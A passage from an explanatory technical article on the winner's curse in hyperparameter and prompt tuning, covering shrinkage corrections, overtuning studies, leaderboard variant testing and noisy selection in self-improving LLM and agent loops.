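| True lead of the best configuration in the sweep | m_K s | 1.6 points |
| Regret (best true lead minus winner's true lead) | m_K (s − s² / √(s² + e²)) | 0.7 points |

About two-thirds of the winner's lead is luck, and the engineer also loses 0.7 points by usually picking a rate that is not the best of the 30. The winner's measured score is 1.3 points above the best configuration's expected score. Adding the 0.7-point regret gives the overstatement of 2.0 points, consistent with the identity of Berman and colleagues.

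The actual winner scored 84.0, a lead of 3.0. Keeping 31% of that lead gives 0.9, so the estimate of its expected score is 81.9. Even with s and e known, the winner's real lead has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(1 − 0.31), or 0.7 points, around the estimate. A true expected score of 83 would be somewhat unlikely but plausible, while 84 would be very unlikely.

Any error in the sweep average also carries over to the estimate, including error from the choice of test questions (standard error 1.2 points). This matters if someone plans to publish 81.9 as the model's accuracy.

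### Finding the reliability

In practice the engineer doesn't know s, but can estimate it by running a few configurations several times to measure e, then subtracting e² from the variance of the sweep's scores. If the 30 scores have a variance of 2.08 and e² is 1.44, the estimate of s² is 2.08 − 1.44 = 0.64.

This estimate is rough. The standard error of a variance calculated from 30 scores is about a quarter of the variance, or 0.55 here. The true s² could easily be 0.1 or 1.2, which would put the reliability at 0.06 or 0.45 and the winner's expected score at 81.2 or 82.4. Both expected scores are well below 84.0, so the sweep gives better evidence that the winner's score is too high than it does of the size of the error.

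Hu and Tang tested the subtraction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. When the models scored each rewrite on only 16 tasks, the best rewrite's lead over its competitors was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking each winner's lead by the estimated reliability brought the average within 0.6 points of the true value. But the reliability estimate from a single search had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so the correction is more accurate on average over many searches than for any one search.

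*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a related weakness in the Bayesian remedy, which removes the bias completely only if the assumed spread of true values is right. People who know little tend to assume a wide spread, which implies high reliability and therefore very little shrinkage. In the extreme case, an analyst who considers any true score equally plausible makes no correction at all.

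### Smaller real differences

Luck matters more when the configurations are close in quality. If the true scores of the learning rates in the sweep had a standard deviation of 2.0 points instead of 0.8, the winner would lead by 4.8 points on average, of which 3.5 would be real. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it would lead by 2.6 points, of which only 0.3 would be real.

Smith and Winkler simulated a smaller version of this, with three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. A programming error made the overstatement reported in their 2006 paper too small. The figures shown here are from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) and are in noise standard deviations.

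| Distance between neighbouring true values | Overstatement (2006) | Overstatement (corrected) | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected overstatement falls much more slowly. When options are a full noise standard deviation apart, they look clearly different and the chance of picking the best is good, but the winner's score is still too high by about half a standard deviation.

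Tuning in stages narrows the range each round to the settings that did well in the previous one, so the remaining configurations become more alike. If the noise stays the same, the reliability falls from round to round, and luck accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead in the last round than in any earlier one.

### Wider searches

Adding a configuration to a search can never lower the highest score, but the expected score of the winning configuration can rise much less, or even fall. In the table below, only the number of configurations changes. The sweep average stays at 81.0, s at 0.8 and e at 1.2.

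| Configurations, one run each | Winner's measured score | Winner's expected score | Best expected score in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 30 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| 1,000 | 85.7 | 82.4 | 83.6 |

Going from 10 configurations to 50 raises the reported score by 1.0 point but the true score of the chosen configuration by only 0.3. The chosen configuration's measured and true leads over the average both grow in proportion to m_K, and because the reliability is 0.31, the true lead is 0.31 times the measured one. A search of 1,000 configurations would include candidates with true scores 2.6 points above average, but noise would usually prevent them from getting the highest measured score.

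Fifty runs could instead cover ten learning rates with five runs each. Averaging five runs cuts the noise variance from 1.44 to 0.29. The winner's true lead then averages 1.02 points, about the same as the 1.00 from 50 rates with one run each. The overstatement drops from 2.2 points to 0.5, so with noise this large, spreading the runs over more rates mostly inflates the winning score.

The problem is worse if most new candidates are bad. Suppose an agent proposes changes to a working configuration, and each change lowers the expected score by one point. If the agent knows the current configuration's expected score exactly and tests each change once, with noise of 1.2 points, a single change looks like an improvement 20% of the time. At least one of four does 60% of the time, and at least one of 30 almost always does. An agent that keeps the best-looking change then makes the model a point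 worse while recording a gain. Hu and Tang proved that this happens whenever all the candidates are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test items, and that testing more candidates makes accepting a harmful change more likely.

Public leaderboards reward wide searches in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which rates models from people's votes between pairs of answers, let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top rating would be about two standard errors too high. In the paper's example, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer submits several variants and the other developer submits one. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from private testing comes from a better model, but leaderboard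 readers cannot tell how much.

### Noise that the configurations share

The e in the reliability formula includes only the unshared noise, since shared noise drops out of the winner's lead over the average. In the running example, the total noise variance is 1.44 from the runs plus 1.44 from the questions, or 2.88. That is more than the measured scores' variance of 2.08, so an engineer who subtracted all of it would conclude that the learning rate makes no difference. Hu and Tang also subtracted the shared noise in their pilot study, but corrected the method for their main comparison. In their searches, about half of the noise in a candidate's measured gain was shared with the other candidates, because all of them were compared with the same current instruction.

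Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to test configurations on the same questions. They made eight configurations of one seven-billion-parameter language model by combining two temperatures, prompts with and without worked examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each configuration answered 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, and they treated its score on all of them as its true score. They then simulated thousands of small searches with 64 questions each.

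When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.1 points above the true score of the best configuration. When each configuration answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. The winner's true score was also below the best configuration's, a gap called regret, by 0.4 points with shared questions and 2.5 with separate ones. The winner's score therefore overstated its own true score by 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 with separate ones. The overstatement is larger with separate questions partly because eight questions measure a model less precisely than 64 do, and partly because an easy set of eight helps only one configuration. The shared design did better in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to decide, but it requires eight times as many model answers for the same number of questions.

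Models tested on the same questions still differ in which ones they happen to get right, so when many similar models are near the top of a leaderboard, the highest score tends to be inflated by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models and agents had attempted the same 500 tasks. The method draws a smaller random set of tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, ranks all the models on it, and measures how far the leader's score on that set exceeds its score on all 500. The correction is the average excess over thousands of draws, scaled to 500 tasks. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the correlation between models without a formula for it.

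The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. That is about half the standard error of a single score on 500 tasks, even with 173 entries. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Their method measures only luck in which tasks were chosen, so an agent that had an unusually good run on all 500 would keep that advantage in every draw.

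### Unequal noise

Some configurations have noisier scores than others. A high learning rate may work well with one seed and poorly with another, and a search may test some configurations on fewer questions to save money. Noisy configurations win too often because their scores vary more widely, so more of them are very high or very low.

Arbuzov calculated how often each of ten bidders would win an auction if they all estimated the value of the same item and differed only in their noise, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder won 0.85% of the auctions and the noisiest won 20.5%, whereas each would win 10% with equal noise. When they won, the most precise bidder overestimated the value by 0.30 on average and the noisiest by 1.41. A bidder with no noise would win only if the other nine all guessed too low, which happens on average once in 512 auctions. The same calculation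 applies to ten equally good configurations whose scores differ only in noise.

School rankings show the effect. Arbuzov cites a 2007 article by the statistician Howard Wainer, who found that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times the expected number. Small schools average over fewer pupils, so their scores vary more, and they are also common at the bottom of such rankings.

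The solution is to calculate a separate reliability for each configuration. *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions* (2025) gives a formula of this kind for economists who estimate the effects of many separate units, each measured a different number of times. For configuration i, with n_i runs and noise e_i in each run, it becomes

reliability of i = s² / (s² + e_i²/n_i)

Suppose the engineer ran learning rate A once and got 84.0, and ran rate B four times and got an average of 83.5. A has a reliability of 0.31, so its estimated expected score is 81.9. Averaging four runs reduces B's noise variance to 1.44/4 = 0.36, so its reliability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64. Its estimated expected score is 81.0 + 0.64 × 2.5 = 82.6, which makes B the better choice despite its lower observed score.

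Shrinkage can change the ranking of configurations only if some scores are noisier than others. In that case, it can improve the choice of configuration as well as the published score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by the shrunken scores is at least as good on average as choosing by the raw ones, provided the assumed distributions are right.

### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

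A few very bad configurations can make the reliability estimate too high. Suppose two of the highest learning rates make training fail and score 50%, while the other 28 behave as before. The sweep average falls to 78.9 and the variance of the scores rises to about 62. Subtracting the noise variance of 1.44 and dividing by 62 gives a reliability of 0.98, and the formula puts the winner's expected score at 83.9. The two failures don't help identify the best of the 28 working rates, so the engineer should leave them out of all the calculations.

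Hu and Tang had a milder form of this problem. Most of their models' rewrites were harmful and a few were disastrous, so the distribution of true effects had a long tail on the bad side. The bell-curve formula overestimated reliability where the tails were heavy. Across nine settings, its predictions of the share of the lead that the winner keeps were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of effects. If the long tail is instead on the good side, with a few configurations truly far better than the rest, a score far above the others is more likely to be real than the formula suggests.

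The noise may also not follow a bell curve. A model that usually scores 97% can gain at most three points through luck but can lose many more. In the simulations of Viakhirev and colleagues, three groups of classifiers scored above 95% in every configuration. With eight separate test items per configuration, the winner in these groups scored 2.1 to 2.4 points above the best true score, while bell-curve noise of the same size predicted 7.6 to 7.9. The bell curve became more accurate with more questions. Across all their simulations, the typical ratio of actual to predicted excess rose from 0.60 with 16 questions in total to 0.96 with 1,024. In a few cases, mostly with large tests and extreme pass rates, the bell curve underestimated the excess.

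Viakhirev and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for independent noise of any shape. The average of the highest noise value among K scores is at most

√((K − 1)/(2K)) × √(sum of the K noise variances)

For 30 learning rates with noise of 1.2 points, this comes to 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a bell curve. A winner's overstatement can't exceed the highest noise value in its sweep, so the average overstatement is also at most 4.6 points, whatever the true scores are. This limit is too loose to use as an estimate, but someone who knows only the size of the noise can still use it to conclude that a winner 10 points ahead of its rivals is probably not just lucky.

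### A sweep is not a random sample

The formulas treat the 30 expected scores as independent draws from a bell curve, which does not fit scores across learning rates. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of only 1.27, so they should perform similarly, and performance often rises to a broad peak and then falls as the rate increases.

Suppose the expected scores follow a parabola that peaks in the middle of the sweep on a logarithmic scale, with the same standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best rate then leads the average by only 0.9 points, not 1.6, because many rates near the peak are almost equally good and the larger deviations are all on the low side. The formula gives 0.9 as the winner's average true lead, but the winner could average that much only if the engineer found the best rate every time. The real average must be lower, so 81.9 is too high an estimate of the winner's expected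 score for a sweep of this shape.

The regret is smaller too, because every choice near a broad peak performs nearly as well as the best one. Picking a lucky winner there does little harm to the model, although its score is misleading. The formula also ignores the scores of the rates next to the winner. A curve fitted through the sweep would pull each score towards its neighbours instead of towards the average of all 30.

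## How often tuning picks the wrong configuration

The formulas for overstatement and regret depend on assumptions about the noise and the spread of true scores. A more direct method is to record many searches, score their configurations on data the searches never used, and count how often they chose a poor one. Researchers have done this with thousands of ordinary tuning runs and, in late 2026, with loops in which language models try to improve their own instructions.

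### Four ways to measure a bad choice

Schneider and colleagues consider a search that tries configurations one after another. At any point, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Their paper minimises an error. For scores where higher is better, the definitions become:

- Overtuning is the best test score of any incumbent so far, minus the current incumbent's test score.
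- Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest gain in test score that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration.
- Meta-overfitting is the current incumbent's validation score minus its test score.
- Test regret is the best test score of any configuration tried so far, minus the current incumbent's test score.

The test score estimates the expected score, so meta-overfitting estimates the overstatement and test regret estimates the regret. A hypothetical search with four configurations shows how these quantities differ.

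| Step | Configuration | Validation | Test | Incumbent | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Meta-overfitting | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (default) | 78.0 | 77.0 | A | 0 | undefined | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 81.0 | 80.0 | B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 80.5 | 81.0 | B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | D | 82.0 | 79.0 | D | 1.0 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At step 3, C is the best configuration on new data, but its validation score is too low to replace B. The search now has a regret of one point but no overtuning, because C was never the incumbent. At step 4, D replaces B and is one point worse on new data. The search had gained three points over the default and has now lost one of them, so the relative overtuning is 0.33. If D had scored below 77.0 on the test, the relative overtuning would be above 1, and keeping the default would have been better than tuning.

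A search can overtune and still be worthwhile. Schneider and colleagues give the example of someone who tries a single configuration, with 65% accuracy on new data, and so cannot overtune. Someone else tries ten configurations and ends at 78%, having passed over one that would have given 80%. The second person has overtuned by two points but has a model that is 13 points more accurate.

### Seven collections of tuning runs

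Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results in which other researchers had recorded validation and test scores for every configuration. The searches used random sampling or a fixed grid and ranged from about 29 configurations per run on 176 classification data sets to 62,208 per run on four regression data sets.

Relative overtuning divides by the gain from tuning, so it becomes unstable when that gain is close to zero. The researchers therefore left out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the first configuration's test score by more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best gain. About 10% ended with a configuration that did worse on new data than the first or default one.

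That 10% is about 6% of all runs, but the share of harmful searches could be higher. If the default does better on new data than every configuration that replaces it, the denominator is zero and the filter removes the run, so the percentages leave out searches that only made performance worse.

Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect. Overtuning compares the current incumbent with whichever incumbent had the best test score, and the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If two configurations disagree on 5% of 5,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.3 points, three times the threshold for counting a gain, so some runs that seem to have lost a little probably lost nothing.

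Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. It was almost absent in a collection of small neural networks on four regression data sets, and rare in two other neural network collections. In TabRepo, which covers many algorithms on 175 tabular data sets, and in a collection called "reshuffling", more than half of the runs showed overtuning and over 15% had a relative overtuning above 1. The pooled figures therefore depend on how many runs each collection contributes. An engineer can better judge the risk from the collection most like their own problem.

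### Data, validation method and search length

The reshuffling collection is the most informative about causes because its designers varied one thing at a time. It is named after a separate experiment in which the tuner draws a new data split for every configuration. The main part has 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, with ten repeats of every combination of four algorithms, three metrics, three data sizes, four validation methods and ten data sets.

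Schneider and colleagues fitted one regression for the odds that a run shows any overtuning and another for the size of the relative overtuning when there is some. The table converts their coefficients into ratios relative to a baseline search, which tunes Elastic Net, a simple linear model, for accuracy on 500 examples with a single 80/20 train/validation split.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when present |
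|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five random 80/20 splits | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| Small neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
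| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |

More data and more thorough validation both help, as the theory predicts, because they reduce noise in the validation scores. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and log loss measures how good its predicted probabilities are. Overtuning was more common with these two metrics than with accuracy, but smaller when it occurred. A likely reason is that accuracy is coarse. With 500 examples, the validation set has 100, so accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point and many configurations tie. If a tie leaves the incumbent in place, the incumbent changes less often, and each change carries a larger risk.

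XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees, look far worse than the linear model. This may be partly because relative overtuning is divided by the gain from tuning, so it is large for any algorithm that gains little. In two of the other collections, tree methods of this kind were relatively robust and neural networks overtuned more.

Longer searches overtuned more often. By the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning were about 1.7 times as high after 250 configurations as after 50, but hardly changed between 250 and 500. In a random search, the incumbent (the best configuration so far) rarely changes late. Configuration number t becomes the incumbent with probability 1/t, so a search of 50 has about 4.5 incumbents on average and a search of 500 only about 6.8.

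For CatBoost tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single split, further regressions estimate an overstatement of about 5.1 points and a regret of 1.8 at the end of the search. Repeated cross-validation reduces these to about 2.3 and 1.0. In both cases, the overstatement is more than twice the regret.

Bayesian optimisation uses a model of the earlier scores to decide what to try next. Compared with random search, it slightly raised the odds of overtuning but reduced the size of the overtuning by about a quarter. These runs picked the configuration with the best raw score, but a noise-aware version could instead choose by the model's average prediction. Schneider and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. With so many data points, nearly every effect is statistically significant, so the sizes of the ratios are more informative than the p-values.

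### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A random search on a few hundred examples is a mild case, because many of the configurations it draws are reasonable. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied in October 2026, most candidates were harmful. In each round, a language model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set of questions that stays the same for all 20 rounds. Under the usual rule, greedy acceptance, the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.

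Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. They used two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and ran each setting with eight seeds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), recognising what a bank's customer wants (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. The table shows results for greedy loops with selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions.

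| Setting | Final score minus held-out accuracy (16 / 64 / 256) | Real gain over the first instruction (16 / 64 / 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

When the tuning loops selected configurations using 16 questions, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points using 256 questions. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions improved by 12.5 points on their own selection sets, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, held-out accuracy did improve, and it improved more with a larger selection set, so the noise in small sets also led to worse choices there.

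The greedy loops commonly accepted harmful rewrites, however many questions they used for scoring. With 16 questions, 13 of the 69 accepted rewrites lowered held-out accuracy by 1.8 points or more. With 256 questions, 17 of 150 did. Differences in held-out accuracy are measured to within about 2 points, so smaller losses are hard to tell from noise. In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting.

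The loops with 16 questions accepted fewer than half as many rewrites as those with 256. One possible cause is that a lucky instruction's score is too high on the same questions used to test the next rewrites, so a slightly better rewrite will usually seem worse. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could stop a loop from accepting bad rewrites, or from replacing a mediocre instruction.

A small TREC test with three seeds used 64 new questions in every round. The loops accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, but their final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that using new questions in each round does not necessarily make a loop better.

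### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Demanding stronger evidence for each rewrite might keep out harmful ones that greedy acceptance lets in. Hu and Tang compared three rules with greedy acceptance, the first being McNemar's test at the 5% level. With 16 questions, a rewrite must correct at least five wrong answers to pass, and more if it spoils any right ones. The test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, and on TREC it ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance.

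The second rule uses a pilot run to estimate how much rewrites typically help or harm, shrinks each measured gain accordingly, and accepts a rewrite only if the shrunken gain is positive. The third, select-then-confirm, chooses the best rewrite on half the questions and accepts it only if it beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, these two rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the rules may do no harm. But the comparison with the pilot-based rule had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement, so a large benefit is unlikely.

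The pilot-based rule did better than greedy acceptance on single decisions with fresh questions. An average decision on 16 questions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points under greedy acceptance and raised it by 0.28 points under the pilot-based rule. This was mostly because the pilot-based rule accepted rewrites in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under greedy acceptance, and more than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful. The advantage disappeared over whole runs, where lock-in had already made greedy acceptance more cautious and where an occasional large improvement made up for many small losses.

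A small audit is more useful for reporting a loop's progress. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on questions the loop had never used for selection. The loops with 16 selection questions had overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average. An audit with 64 questions removed this bias and cut the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. It required 128 extra answers, a tenth of the loop's budget. The remaining error is about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

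The problem persisted with newer models and better starting points. Tuning loops for Qwen3.5-4B that started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions showed average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

### Choosing between versions of an agent

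Zeng, Lan and colleagues examined the same kind of loop for agents in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026). They ran seven agent evolution methods with six models on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 separate runs. These methods repeatedly edit the text or code around a language model, such as its prompt, scaffold or skills (documents of advice for particular kinds of work), but leave its parameters unchanged.

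In an experiment on selection alone, a model wrote 100 skills, and an agent ran with each of them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks, at least eight times per task. A selector saw only the first attempt, and the other attempts were used to determine which skills were better. Given two skills, choosing the one with the higher score was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection rules of two published methods, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read and judged the full record of an attempt were right 45 to 49% of the time.

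A short calculation shows why so little evidence gives this result. Suppose that an agent passes a task with probability p with one skill and q with another, and that a selector sees one attempt with each and guesses when both pass or both fail. It picks the better skill with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2

If one skill is 10 points better on that task, the selector picks it 55% of the time. If the gap is 3 points, the selector picks the better skill 51.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 49.7%. One or two pass-or-fail attempts should therefore produce near-chance selection when the skills are similar. The near-chance result does not show that selection would still fail with 20 attempts.

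Zeng and colleagues argue that good candidates exist and that the loops fail to recognise them. Their evidence that such candidates exist is weaker. They tested another 100 skills on ten tasks, 16 times each, and the best skill passed 57.5% of its 160 attempts, 8.3 points above the average. But a pass rate from 160 attempts has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, and the best of 100 identical skills would be expected to score 2.5 standard errors above the average, or about 8 to 10 points, through luck alone.

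The other comparison accounts for this luck. It picks the best skill separately for each task, then simulates what the same procedure would show if all the skills were equally good. The real skills did 3.4 points better than the simulated ones. That gap ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 points depending on a setting in the estimate, and at the low end the uncertainty bands overlap. Some skills are probably a little better than others.

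The whole-run results are clearer. The team retested every intermediate version from eight runs of each of two methods on the same 18 validation tasks, using eight attempts per task instead of the loop's one. The loops' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. All the runs started from the same version, and by the last round the standard deviation in true quality between runs was 2.0 to 4.9 points, depending on the method and model. Runs could also diverge if better selection led each to different improvements, but then the average would rise. Random changes would produce a flat or falling average with growing variation, as happened here.

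The same noise affects comparisons between methods. In simulated results tables with one run and one evaluation for each of four methods, the truly best method ranked first 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. On the other three benchmarks, it ranked first 51 to 73% of the time.

Tuning loops do find improvements when they are large enough. In one spreadsheet benchmark, a faulty grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so telling the agent to write plain values raised its score by about 30 points. All eight runs of one method found this. With a corrected grader, the same advice added only about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and only two of 12 new runs ended with an agent that followed it. These experiments cover agents whose tasks either pass or fail, and the detailed study of selection used one benchmark and one model. Scores are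 much less noisy when a search uses a finer-grained score or thousands of test questions.

### Where a noisy ranking is good enough

Other evidence is more reassuring. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of Kaggle machine learning competitions, which found little sign of substantial overfitting even though entrants had tested their models repeatedly on the same public data. They also cite a 2025 comparison on 64 data sets, in which Bayesian optimisation overstated its results more than random search did but found slightly better configurations.

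Hu and Tang saw something similar in GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. They gave it 16, 64 or 256 validation questions from TREC, with the same total number of test calls each time. Its scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 questions, by 6.2 with 64 and not at all with 256, but the real gains were similar, at 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points. The small set made comparisons noisier, but testing each candidate took fewer calls, so GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, had the same pool of candidate instructions regardless of the number of questions, and the larger set roughly doubled its real gain, from 5.8 points to 11.4.

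Noisy scores can be much less reliable for ranking the best configurations than for ranking configurations overall. Jiang, Shen and Li (2021), in *Automated Hyperparameter Optimization Challenge at CIKM 2021 AnalyticCup*, described their winning entry in a tuning contest on industrial recommendation tasks. Each configuration went through 14 stages of evaluation, with a provisional score after each. The team checked how often provisional scores put pairs of configurations in the same order as the final scores. The orders matched more than 95% of the time across all configurations, but only about 50 to 70% of the time among the top 1%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

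Once 40 configurations had gone through all the stages, they stopped any new one whose provisional score was not in the top half at stage seven. They did not use provisional scores to choose between good configurations.

The same noise gives both figures, because the top 1% are much closer together than the rest. If the true scores and the noise follow bell curves with standard deviations s and e, a single score for each of two configurations puts them in the right order with probability

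1/2 + arctan(s/e)/π

For the scores to put 95% of pairs in the right order, real differences must be about six times as large as the noise. At 60%, they are only a third as large as the noise. In the sweep of 30 learning rates, with s at 0.8 points and e at 1.2, the scores put about 69% of pairs in the right order. That is enough to discard the worst rates, but not to tell whether the top-scoring rate is better than those that scored just below it.

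## Testing the winner against nearby configurations

The engineer can find out more about the winner by running several new learning rates very close to it. A rate 5% higher or lower should have almost the same expected score, so these runs show roughly what the winner would score with ordinary luck. Claesen and De Moor suggested an analysis of this kind but did not describe how to do it. A workable version has five steps:

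1. Choose how to measure the distance between two configurations, and pick a small distance d.
2. Decide how much the expected score could plausibly change over that distance, and how noisy a single run is.
3. Draw m new configurations, the neighbours, at random within distance d of the winner.
4. Run each neighbour once, with a new seed, on the same test questions as the sweep.
5. Compare the winner's score with the neighbours' average.

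### Measuring distance

What usually matters for a learning rate is its ratio to another rate. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 tends to have about as much effect as going from 0.01 to 0.02. A logarithmic distance reflects this:

d(x, x′) = |log₁₀ x − log₁₀ x′|

On a base-10 log scale, rates that differ by a factor of ten are 1 apart, and rates that differ by a factor of two are 0.30 apart. Adjacent rates in the sweep are 0.10 apart. If the winning rate is 0.0028, the rates within 0.05 of it run from about 0.0025 to 0.0031. To draw one, the engineer picks a random number u between −0.05 and 0.05 and multiplies 0.0028 by 10^u.

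For other settings, Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, recommend starting with a logarithmic scale for values that must be positive, a logit scale for values with both a lower and an upper limit, and an ordinary scale for the rest. The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the two ends of the range between 0 and 1. For example, momentum is a number in that range that controls how much of one training step carries over into the next. On the logit scale, changing it from 0.90 to 0.99 is 6.6 times as large a change as going from 0.50 to 0.59.

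When several settings vary at once, a common choice is to rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and take the straight-line distance between configurations, as Bateni, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025) did in *Hyperparameter Optimization via Budget Allocation in Lipschitz Spaces*. Settings without an order, such as the type of training algorithm or the wording of a prompt, have no obvious distance between their values, so the simplest solution is to keep them at the winner's values.

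### The Lipschitz check

The Lipschitz condition limits how fast the expected score f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

If the expected score changes by at most 2 points per factor of ten in learning rate (L = 2), two learning rates 0.05 apart on a log10 scale have expected scores within 0.1 points of each other.

Let w be the winner and let every neighbour lie within distance d of it. The condition gives f(w) ≤ f(x_i) + L·d for each neighbour x_i. The same must then hold for their average expected score f̄, so f(w) ≤ f̄ + L·d. The engineer doesn't know f(w) or f̄, only the measured scores, which include the shared noise s and the unshared noise u:

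y_w = f(w) + s + u_w

ȳ = f̄ + s + ū

Subtracting the second line from the first removes s, and the Lipschitz condition then gives

y_w − ȳ − L·d ≤ u_w − ū

The left side is the winner's excess over its neighbours, less an allowance for distance. The right side contains only luck. If a single run has noise with standard deviation e, the average of m neighbours has noise variance e²/m. For a configuration that someone picked before seeing any scores, the right side would therefore have a variance of e² + e²/m. Dividing the left side by the square root of this gives the check:

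z = (y_w − ȳ − L·d) / (e √(1 + 1/m))

Suppose the engineer runs six neighbours within 0.05 of the winner and they average 81.8. With L = 2 and e = 1.2, the allowance is 0.1, so the remaining excess is 84.0 − 81.8 − 0.1 = 2.1 points. The standard error is 1.2 × √(7/6) = 1.3 points, so z is about 1.6.

For a configuration picked in advance, noise would produce a z of 1.6 or more only about 5% of the time. But the winner had the highest of 30 scores, and the highest of 30 pure-noise scores is more than 1.6 standard deviations above their expected score about 80% of the time. The figure for z is lower because z also includes noise from the neighbours, which were not selected for their scores. If the winner's excess were only luck, z would still exceed 1.6 about two-thirds of the time, so luck is enough to explain the result.

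The engineer can now estimate the winner's expected score from its neighbours. If the limit L is right, the winner's expected score is at most 0.1 points above the neighbours' average expected score. The neighbours' measured average has a standard error of 1.2/√6, so the better estimate is about 81.8 ± 0.5, roughly two points below the winner's measured 84.0. Shrinking the winner's score towards the sweep average gave almost the same figure, 81.9, without using any runs near the winner. The neighbours' average should leave out the winner's own score, because that score was selected partly for its luck and including it would raise the estimate to 82.1.

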